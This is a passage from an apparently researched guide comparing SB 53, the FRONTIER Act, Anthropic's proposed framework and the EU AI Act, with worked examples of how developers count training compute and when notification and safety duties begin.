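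Under SB 53, a developer's tier can change only once a year, except through an acquisition. The FRONTIER Act would apply its financial tests on the first day of every month, so a developer near $1 billion in spending would need to track its rolling three-year total. Once it qualified as large, it would have 90 days to publish a safety framework, retain an auditor and register with the Department of Commerce, though no developer would have to do these things until a year after enactment. A developer that published its framework 90 days late could be fined up to $90 million.

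If a company already meets both financial conditions when it starts training its first frontier model, the 90 days appear to run from that day, because the bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained such a model or "initiated the training". Its framework could therefore fall due before the model is finished. The company would also need to register in time, because the bill forbids an unregistered large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

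The bill would also create the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them by regulation. Any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after its final publication and would leave earlier obligations in place. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

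This restriction can conflict with the criteria for using the power. The Under Secretary must set each threshold where it best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. If better algorithms made models at 5 × 10^25 dangerous, a lower threshold would better meet the criteria, but only Congress could set one. Developers would gain some certainty, since no regulation could extend the requirements to a model that was below the threshold when they planned it.

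### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) published its own proposals in June as the *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if the developer's yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that a capability-based threshold may eventually make sense because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

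The framework has a single tier, so only developers that meet both conditions would have any obligations, and they would have all of them, including a safety framework, regular risk reports, outside evaluation and a security programme. Small companies would therefore have fewer duties than under SB 53, even though the compute threshold is ten times lower.

The following table applies the three tests to invented companies. It assumes that their revenue and spending have been steady for three years and that the bill and the framework count the same spending.

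| Company | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with modest funding | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $200 million | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Exempt |
| Start-up with heavy funding | 2 × 10^26 | $30 million | $1.5 billion | Lower tier | Middle tier | Full duties |
| Industrial group with a small AI unit | 2 × 10^26 | $20 billion, of which $100 million from AI | $300 million | Higher tier | Lowest tier | Exempt |
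| AI company with mid-sized models | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $4 billion | Exempt | Exempt | Full duties |
| Leading AI laboratory | 10^27 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Higher tier | Highest tier | Full duties |

The tests give the same result for the leading laboratory but different results for nearly every other developer. The strangest case is the industrial group, which SB 53 puts in the higher tier because of revenue unrelated to AI. Anthropic's framework would exempt the group entirely, although it has trained a model with twenty times the framework's threshold compute. Whether the AI company with mid-sized models is covered depends on whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

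In the autumn Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, and sent it to members of Congress. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the draft represents the framework's proposals. The AEGIS Act is at a much earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act. When Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it in November, it was a private draft with no bill number or committee.

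Specialists mostly judged Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI agreed, though he called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that it would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Department of Commerce to set standards for them, but credited it with better provisions on developers' security. The objection about standards matters for a law built on a compute threshold because both the threshold and the duties attached to it will become outdated. The department would have little power to make rules, so it would have to ask Congress to update them.

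### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, criticized the draft the day after Politico's report. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

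Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), published on 2 December, reports his argument that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that the rules would favour established companies, because a large laboratory can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than a small one.

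Sacks is right about the gap, since frontier models in 2023 were trained with roughly 10^25 operations. The 10^26 threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act is also now below the training compute of the leading models, by a factor of ten.

Sacks's conclusion about small developers does not follow if the revenue and spending condition applies. Under Anthropic's framework, a company with $100 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties at 10^25 or 10^26. It could not easily reach 10^27 without losing the exemption, because the final training run alone would cost about $700 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler use. Independent developers and ordinary start-ups would therefore avoid the costs that worry Sacks. The start-ups that would have duties are those spending more than $1 billion a year, which are hard to describe as small developers.

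A better objection, suggested by Sacks's word "eventually", is that the compute threshold could soon exclude few large software companies. At the same rental price, a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $7 million, so almost any of them could soon afford one. The duties would then depend almost entirely on the financial condition. If software companies come to earn most of their revenue from products that contain AI, many could pass $500 million in "AI-derived revenue", a term the framework does not define, while training only modest models of their own. The yearly review could correct this by raising the compute threshold, but only if the agency had the power to change it and used that power.

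This applies to the draft bill only if the bill keeps the condition, which is still unclear. Baker Botts attributes the $500 million and $1 billion figures to the framework and does not say whether they are in the bill. The spokesperson's statement that the bill represents the framework's proposals suggests that they are. Sacks's claim that the bill would reach most of Silicon Valley suggests that they are not, or at least that he expects many companies to exceed those figures. The bill's definition of a covered developer is the first thing to check when assessing his objection.

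### Preemption and the prospects for federal law

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. A federal act could therefore remove developers' state duties as well as add federal ones.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. The word "new" might leave room to argue that duties already in force would survive, but the sponsors evidently intended to replace them. States could still enforce general laws, protections for minors, and rules for companies that deploy or use AI.

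This would reduce some developers' duties and increase others'. The industrial group in the table above must publish a safety framework under SB 53, but in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier it would only have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The heavily funded start-up would move from California's lower tier to a federal tier that requires a framework and a yearly audit.

The sponsors have since changed course. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that proposes "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal act would override only state laws that are less protective, so the industrial group would probably keep its duty under California law to publish a framework. Developers would have to compare state and federal rules one duty at a time, and it is not yet clear who would decide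 which rule is more protective. The sponsors had not released the full revised text by the end of November.

Anthropic's positions on preemption are harder to reconcile. In its June framework, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only in the areas that regime covers. Its draft bill would nevertheless replace the three state laws with a regime that many specialists consider weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim reports that after the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

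The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Department of Justice task force to challenge these laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must still comply unless a court intervenes.

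SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. Developers could then choose to report under the federal rule, but breaking it would also violate SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with any federal ones, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

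The FRONTIER Act's chances of passing in 2026 looked poor. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December, but the bill was still under revision in late November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The next House will have a Democratic majority, and the new bill would probably be the version that protects stronger state laws. John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are preparing a separate Senate draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

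A developer approaching 10^26 in early 2027 should therefore prepare for the state laws. Most of that work would still be useful under the FRONTIER Act, which has the same compute threshold and requires many of the same documents. The main addition to make now is a monthly record of AI development spending going back three years, because none of the state laws requires one and it would be tedious to reconstruct within 90 days.

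## How to count training compute

A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design or from the chips used to train it. The European Commission describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines and accepts any other method that is accurate enough. SB 53 does not specify a method. The arithmetic is simple either way, and the difficulty is mostly in deciding which computing to count.

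### Counting from the architecture

For an ordinary language model, training compute C is roughly six times the number of parameters P times the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 comes from the two passes that the training program makes over each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. The chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass traces the prediction error back through the model. For each parameter, the program calculates how the error would change if the parameter changed, and how it would change if the incoming number changed, which the layer before needs. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for predicting how models improve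 with scale, uses the same split. Adjusting the parameters afterwards adds very little compute, since the program does it only once for a large batch of tokens.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a larger example. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that the Llama 3 models were trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the 405-billion-parameter version. The German magazine article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, though RTR may well have used the same formula.

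D counts a token each time the model trains on it, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. The training compute was roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold for general-purpose models. If the developer had counted each token only once, it would have calculated less than 10^21 FLOP.

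Many large models have a mixture-of-experts architecture, which divides most of the parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts add no compute for that token, so P should count only active parameters, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, also defined P this way. The final guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but offer the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer can use the Commission's more general rule and multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which again gives about 6 × active parameters × tokens.

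The formula leaves out one kind of work. A language model compares each token with the others in the same passage, a step called attention, and this takes more arithmetic as passages get longer. The fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench* includes it:

C = 6 × T × [L × (4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV]

Here T is the number of tokens, L the number of layers, d the width of each layer, h the inner width of part of the layer, V the vocabulary size and S the passage length in tokens. All the terms except 2Sd correspond to parameters. In a typical design they come to about 12d² per layer, so attention increases the simple formula's result by a fraction of about S/(6d). With a width of 8,192, which is usual for a 70-billion-parameter model, attention adds about 17% for passages of 8,192 tokens and 267% for passages of 131,072 tokens. Software that skips comparisons with later tokens roughly halves both figures.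 Developers normally do most of their pre-training on fairly short passages, but reinforcement learning can involve very long ones.

The Commission tries to deal with this in a footnote, which allows the simple formula if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the tokens in the context. Any modern language model passes that test, since even for a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is only about 11,000. The ratio makes sense for a model's width, so the Commission may have named the wrong quantity. A developer that trains on long passages should include the attention term even if the footnote allows leaving it out.

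Multiplying parameters by tokens can be awkward for models that process images. *ScAn-Bench* instead uses a software profiler to measure the operations in one forward pass, then multiplies by the number of training samples. As the paper describes it, this method leaves out the backward pass. The omission doesn't matter when researchers compare similar models, but a developer using the method for a legal count would have to multiply the result by three.

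### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U their utilisation, the average share of peak speed they achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

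An Nvidia H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 396 trillion per second. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore take about 7 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take the same cluster more than nine months.

Utilisation is usually the least reliable number in this calculation. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples. If a developer assumed 50% when the true figure was 40%, its total would be a quarter too high. Monitoring software can be misleading here, because "GPU utilisation" often means the share of time a chip was busy with anything. A chip can show 95% by that measure while doing arithmetic at 40% of its peak rate.

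A developer that doesn't know its utilisation can calculate a ceiling on its training compute by assuming 100%. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B. The final run lasted three weeks, and the team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. At the B200's 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, those chips could have performed at most 1.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 6 × 10^23. The final run by itself therefore used far less than the 10^25 threshold, but the model's cumulative total could still be above it, depending on how much compute went into Qwen3.5-397B beforehand.

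Using both methods is worthwhile where the records allow. The 70-billion-parameter model above should need about 4.4 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If the cluster's logs record 6 million, the developer needs to find out whether utilisation was only about 29% or the chips did some work that the architecture count leaves out.

### What the EU guidelines include

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 test, it counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The AI Act's recital gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The table compares the Commission's reading with the much shorter definition in SB 53.

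| Type of computation | EU, toward 10^25 | SB 53, toward 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, parameter updates | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | Yes, under the general rule | Probably |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including rejected samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | Not mentioned |
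| Training models whose weights go into the new one | Yes | Partly addressed |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models and value functions | No | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Not mentioned |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | No | Not mentioned |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | Not mentioned |

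Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. If it isn't publicly accessible, the developer must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because it could not have picked the best 10 without generating the rest. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

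A developer that buys private data or receives it from a partner may not know how much computation went into it. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* similarly had to estimate the number of tokens used to train the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because the published source gave about 800,000 training samples but not their length. The AI Office's draft expressly allowed reasonable estimates where precise information was impractical to obtain. Under the final guidelines, which are less specific, developers should describe any approximations in their notification.

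In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission leaves out the compute that trained the teacher, which makes distillation an obvious way to keep a capable model below the threshold, but it counts the compute the teacher uses to write the training data. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 2 trillion tokens of private data for a student with 8 billion parameters. Writing requires only a forward pass, so it takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student on that data takes 9.6 × 10^22. The student's cumulative compute is about 1.7 × 10^24, nearly all of it from the teacher's writing. The lower test counts only the parameter updates, so the student falls just below its 10^23 threshold.

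Some developers use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and the teacher assesses them. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) estimates that a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a training update, which matches the count of two operations out of six per parameter per token. The Commission doesn't mention the teacher's passes in this method, but its general rule seems to include them because they help to shape the student.

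If a developer merges the weights of several models, or starts from weights that already exist, the compute behind those weights counts too. A cumulative total for Thomson would therefore include what Alibaba spent on Qwen3.5-397B. (Separate rules decide whether a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties.)

The Commission excludes compute that improved the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as a research project that led to a better training method. It doesn't say whether to count a large pre-training run that fails. If the developer discards the weights and starts again, the failed run seems to fit the exclusion, since only the engineers learned from it. If a run goes wrong on day 25 and the developer restarts from a copy saved on day 20, the first 20 days must count because they contributed to the final model. The developer can make a good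 argument for leaving out the other five days, but a hardware count will include them unless someone subtracts them.

In deciding whether to count a computation, its purpose matters more than its label. Evaluations are exempt because they only measure the model, but that reason would no longer apply if the developer trained the model on its answers to the tests.

It is less clear whether training after release counts. The recital refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", which, read narrowly, excludes later training. But the Commission tells developers to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle so that they know if it passes the threshold. A developer that stops counting at release is therefore using an interpretation that the Commission doesn't appear to share.

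### Counting reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the text already exists and the model only learns from it. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its own answers, called rollouts, and the developer scores them and trains the model on some or all of them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts about 2 operations per parameter for each token the model processes in generating the answers and 6 for each token it trains on:

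C ≈ 2 × P × (tokens generated) + 6 × P × (tokens trained on)

A developer that trains on every token it generates uses 8 operations per parameter per token, a third more than in pre-training. But a developer can generate many more tokens than it trains on, especially for hard problems. If the model needs 50 attempts to get one correct answer, and the developer trains only on that answer, generation requires 100 operations per parameter for each token of the answer and training requires 6. Counting only the training step would miss about 94% of the compute.

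Researchers do not all count the same steps. Many methods run a second, frozen copy of the model over each answer to stop the trained model from changing too much. For GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts generation, the frozen copy's pass and the full update, for a total of 10 operations. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gets 8 because it counts only one forward pass by the model in training. The higher figure is usually better for a legal count because developers commonly generate answers with one program and train with another, which has to run its own forward pass.

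PPO, an older method, trains a second model, called a critic or value function, to predict how well an answer will score. *Neural Thickets* adds 6 operations for the critic, for a total of 14. The developer can leave out those 6 under the EU guidelines, which exclude the training of value functions.

Scoring the answers also takes compute. Chen and colleagues used other language models to judge open-ended work, and they describe the scoring as an additional inference workload. The Commission exempts training reward models but says nothing about running them. Since the scores determine how the model's parameters change, the cautious reading is that running the judges counts toward training compute.

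In the earlier example, pre-training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer then generates 20 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning and trains on 5 trillion of them. Generation takes 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the updates take 2.1 × 10^24. Pre-training and the updates total 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold. Including generation raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over it.

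In April 2025 the AI Office still described pre-training as the vast majority of cumulative compute and proposed that developers estimate only pre-training compute before a large run. In the final guidelines, published three months later, the Commission asks for an estimate of the cumulative total. The change was right because the pre-training figure becomes a worse guide to the total as developers move more of their compute into reinforcement learning. A developer could keep using that figure in good faith long after its model had passed the threshold.

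The hardware method will overcount here if a developer applies its pre-training utilisation to the whole cluster. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so their utilisation is usually well below that of chips doing pre-training. The developer should calculate compute separately for the chips that generate, score and train, or count tokens instead.

### The error margin

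The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The draft was stricter on approximations, which it presumed valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. Developers report the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

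The margin applies to the estimate and does not move the threshold. A developer that reports 1.2 × 10^25 cannot avoid the presumption by arguing that the true figure might be 9 × 10^24. An estimate below the threshold still calls for caution, because if the true total is 30% higher than an estimate of 7.7 × 10^24, it is about 10^25. A developer with a rough estimate above 7.7 × 10^24 should refine it before concluding that its model is below the threshold.

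A count of pre-training alone is too low to fall within the acceptable margin if the later stages add more than 30% to pre-training compute. In the example above, they add 78%.

### What SB 53 leaves open

SB 53 defines what counts as training compute in a single sentence. In AGORA's copy of the law, the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition lists no exclusions and gives no counting method or error margin.

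Generating answers is an essential part of reinforcement learning, so it very probably counts. It is less clear whether generating synthetic data for pre-training counts, because the wording allows either answer. A developer could argue that generating the data, like collecting text from the internet, was preparation for the original run and not part of it. A regulator could answer that the run could not have happened without the data.

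The law is also unclear about models built on another company's work. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model that was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, using 10^24 of its own. The definition of a frontier model seems to count the original training run, which would make the fine-tuned version a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and the start-up has used less than 1% of the total. It is probably not a frontier developer, although the text leaves room to argue that it is.

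California's SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations, while the EU AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. This could matter if a developer generates rollouts with a version of its model compressed to 8-bit integers, which clearly count under SB 53. Developers would be unwise to rely on the difference, since a count based on the model's architecture gives the same result whatever the number format.

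A developer can avoid most of these questions by listing disputed items on separate lines of its compute ledger and calculating the total with and without them. If both totals are on the same side of 10^26, the disputed items don't affect whether the model crosses the threshold. If only the higher total crosses it, the safest course is to act as though the law applies, because a transparency report costs much less than a dispute with the Attorney General.

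### Common mistakes

Confusing total with active parameters produces the largest error. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the model behind Thomson, has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active for each token, as its name indicates. If its developer had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the correct count would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using total parameters would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 23 times too high and well above the EU threshold.

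It is almost as easy to leave out utilisation and count the chips as though they ran at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, 7 million H100-hours produce 10^25 FLOP, but this mistake would give a count of 2.5 × 10^25.

A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. The H100's peak is about twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit format, and Nvidia also advertises doubled figures for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. A developer that trained on H100s in 16-bit format without sparsity must use 989 trillion operations per second. Using the sparse 16-bit figure or the non-sparse 8-bit figure would double its answer. The Commission counts every operation equally, so a developer can't discount 8-bit operations for being less precise. Switching to a faster format shortens training but doesn't lower the total. If a run mixes formats, the architecture method is simpler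 because it doesn't use peak speed.

Double counting often happens when a developer merges models that share a base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two fine-tuned versions using 5 × 10^23 FLOP each, and merges them. The merged model took 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the full history of both versions counts the base model twice and gives 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25. A developer who calculates compute from hardware use can also double count by including a whole cluster and then adding a separate figure for fine-tuning that ran on the same chips. Recomputation has a smaller effect. To save memory, some training programs discard the results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If a program does this throughout, the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, and the developer may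 subtract the 2 extra operations for the EU count.

Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the training logs looks wrong. A different team may have generated the synthetic data months earlier on a different cluster, or a cloud provider may have run the judge models. Whoever does the count therefore has to list everything that went into the model before looking for the figures.

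## How a model grows into the range, and when to notify

A developer can cross a compute threshold by five routes, not all of which involve training a bigger model. The routes differ mainly in how early the developer can foresee the crossing.

| Route | Example | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| A run planned to exceed the threshold | Pre-training with a budget of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The compute plan, before training starts |
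| Post-training of an existing model | Reinforcement learning takes a model from 8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | Approval of the extra training |
| A larger successor | A new pre-training run with four times the compute | The successor's compute plan |
| Another company's modification | A customer retrains an open-weight model | The modifier's budget, which the original developer may never see |
| A change in the threshold or in revenue | A law's compute figure falls, or sales pass $500 million | A draft amendment or a revenue forecast |

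A run planned above the threshold is the easiest case to handle, because someone has to approve a budget of that size before it begins. A developer is most likely to miss a crossing that happens during post-training, because a different team may do that work months after pre-training, and no single round looks large enough to need a legal review.

A model can cross a threshold without further training if the law changes. In 2025 Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the EU threshold, but that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. If the Commission responded by lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would be above it on the day the amendment took effect. California would probably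 give developers more warning, because only the legislature can change its threshold. To know which of its models such a change would affect, a developer needs a compute total for every model it still offers, including those it has stopped training.

### From 6.3 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25

Pre-training the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 37% below the EU threshold. If the developer then uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on private synthetic data, for example by having the model write 5 trillion tokens and training it on the best 1.9 trillion, the total rises to 7.8 × 10^24. A round of reinforcement learning that adds another 2.5 × 10^24 would cross the threshold 88% of the way through and bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25.

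The developer next plans a successor with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Pre-training alone will take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how the EU duties change, assuming the developer offers both models in the EU and plans each stage only after finishing the previous one.

| Step | Compute so far | Forecast total | What changes under the AI Act |
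|---|---|---|---|
| First model finishes pre-training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose duties apply on release |
| Training on synthetic data ends | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | No new duties, but the developer updates its documentation |
| Developer approves reinforcement learning | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 | Notice is due within two weeks |
| Reinforcement learning passes the threshold | 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties begin and any open-source exemption ends |
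| Developer approves the successor | 0 | 2.4 × 10^25 | A separate notice is due within two weeks |
| Successor is 42% through pre-training | 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties begin for the successor |

The successor needs its own notice because a new pre-training run starts a new model. It also needs its own documentation, training summary and risk assessment. The European Commission lets a developer write one copyright policy for all its models and reuse some of its risk mitigations, so crossing the threshold a second time should take less work than the first.

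SB 53 adds no duties at any of these steps, since even the successor's pre-training takes less than a quarter of 10^26. If the developer again uses about 63% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, the successor's total comes to 3.9 × 10^25. A third model, larger by the same factor, would take 9.1 × 10^25 to pre-train and 1.5 × 10^26 in all. That total is well over California's threshold, but a developer that forecast only pre-training would expect to stay under it, the same mistake as with its first model in the EU.

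### When the EU notice is due

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or "it becomes known that it will be met". Under the Commission's guidelines, notice may be due once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold, even if that isn't yet certain.

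The guidelines also tell developers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week notification period starts then, even though no model exists yet. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute for as long as the model is in use.

Suppose the developer in the example approves the reinforcement learning on 1 March, starts it on 1 April and runs it at a steady rate for 50 days. The model passes 10^25 on 14 May, but notice is due by 15 March, two months earlier. If the developer had planned all three stages from the beginning, it should have given notice before pre-training.

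Article 52 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. A research lead may know in January that the next training round will take the model over the threshold, while the legal team finds out in April. The Commission could reasonably argue that the company knew in January. A developer that lets teams approve their own training runs may therefore miss the notification deadline unintentionally.

Article 52 does not require a developer to wait for a reply after notifying the Commission before training or releasing the model. But the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so the classification is unlikely to stay private.

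*Recital 112*, reproduced by DATUREX, explains why the law requires notice this early. Early notice lets the AI Office anticipate new systemic-risk models and lets developers start talking to the office before release. According to the recital, this is especially important for open-source models, because protective measures may be harder to put in place once the model is public.

A forecast above the threshold triggers the notice, but the systemic-risk duties begin when the model meets the condition. The successor crosses while it is less than half trained, so the Commission expects risk assessment during pre-training. The developer can use the time between notice and crossing to prepare evaluations, though that time can be short, or nonexistent if the developer learns its compute total only after crossing. The guidelines describe no procedure for withdrawing a notice if the developer cancels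 the run, so a short letter explaining that the model will stay below 10^25 would be sensible.

### Starting to train under SB 53

California has no equivalent of the EU notice. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. The law's definition, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute.

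The law doesn't define "initiated". It most naturally means starting the first step of the main pre-training run, so reserving chips or running small experiments would not count. From then on, the developer must comply with the protections for safety staff and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer appears to need its safety framework too. The transparency report isn't due until deployment.

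Post-training makes the starting date less clear. Suppose a model finished pre-training at 8 × 10^25 operations, and in June the developer approves another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning for September. The developer has already initiated the model's training and now intends to take the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so it seems to become a frontier developer when it approves the budget in June. It could argue that it will not begin to train a *frontier* model until September. That reading is possible, but it would gain the developer three months at most, and the developer's own budget papers would be evidence against it.

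Cancelled runs raise a similar problem. If a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 and abandons it at 6 × 10^25, it has not crossed the threshold and no longer intends to. The law's wording suggests that its duties then end. However, the law firm Nelson Mullins says in its compliance guide, *California SB 53*, that once a company qualifies for a model, it keeps its obligations for that model even if later compute falls below the threshold. The guide does not explain why, and the law does not obviously require it. Still, a developer that cancels a run would be wise to keep its whistleblower protections, which takes little effort, and get legal advice before dropping anything else.

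### Forecasting the crossing

Neither law prescribes a way to forecast compute. The developer can begin by listing all the computation it has done or expects to do on a model, up to the last round of post-training anyone has proposed. It should then compare the forecast total, not the compute used so far, with the threshold. In the example, the compute used is still 7.8 × 10^24 when notice becomes due.

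An alarm based only on compute already used would come too late, because 10,000 H100 chips can raise a model's training compute from 7.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in less than a week.

The next step is to give each stage its own error range, because a finished run is much easier to measure than a planned one. After pre-training, the developer in the example might have this forecast:

| Stage | Low | Best estimate | High |
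|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, finished | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data, planned | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
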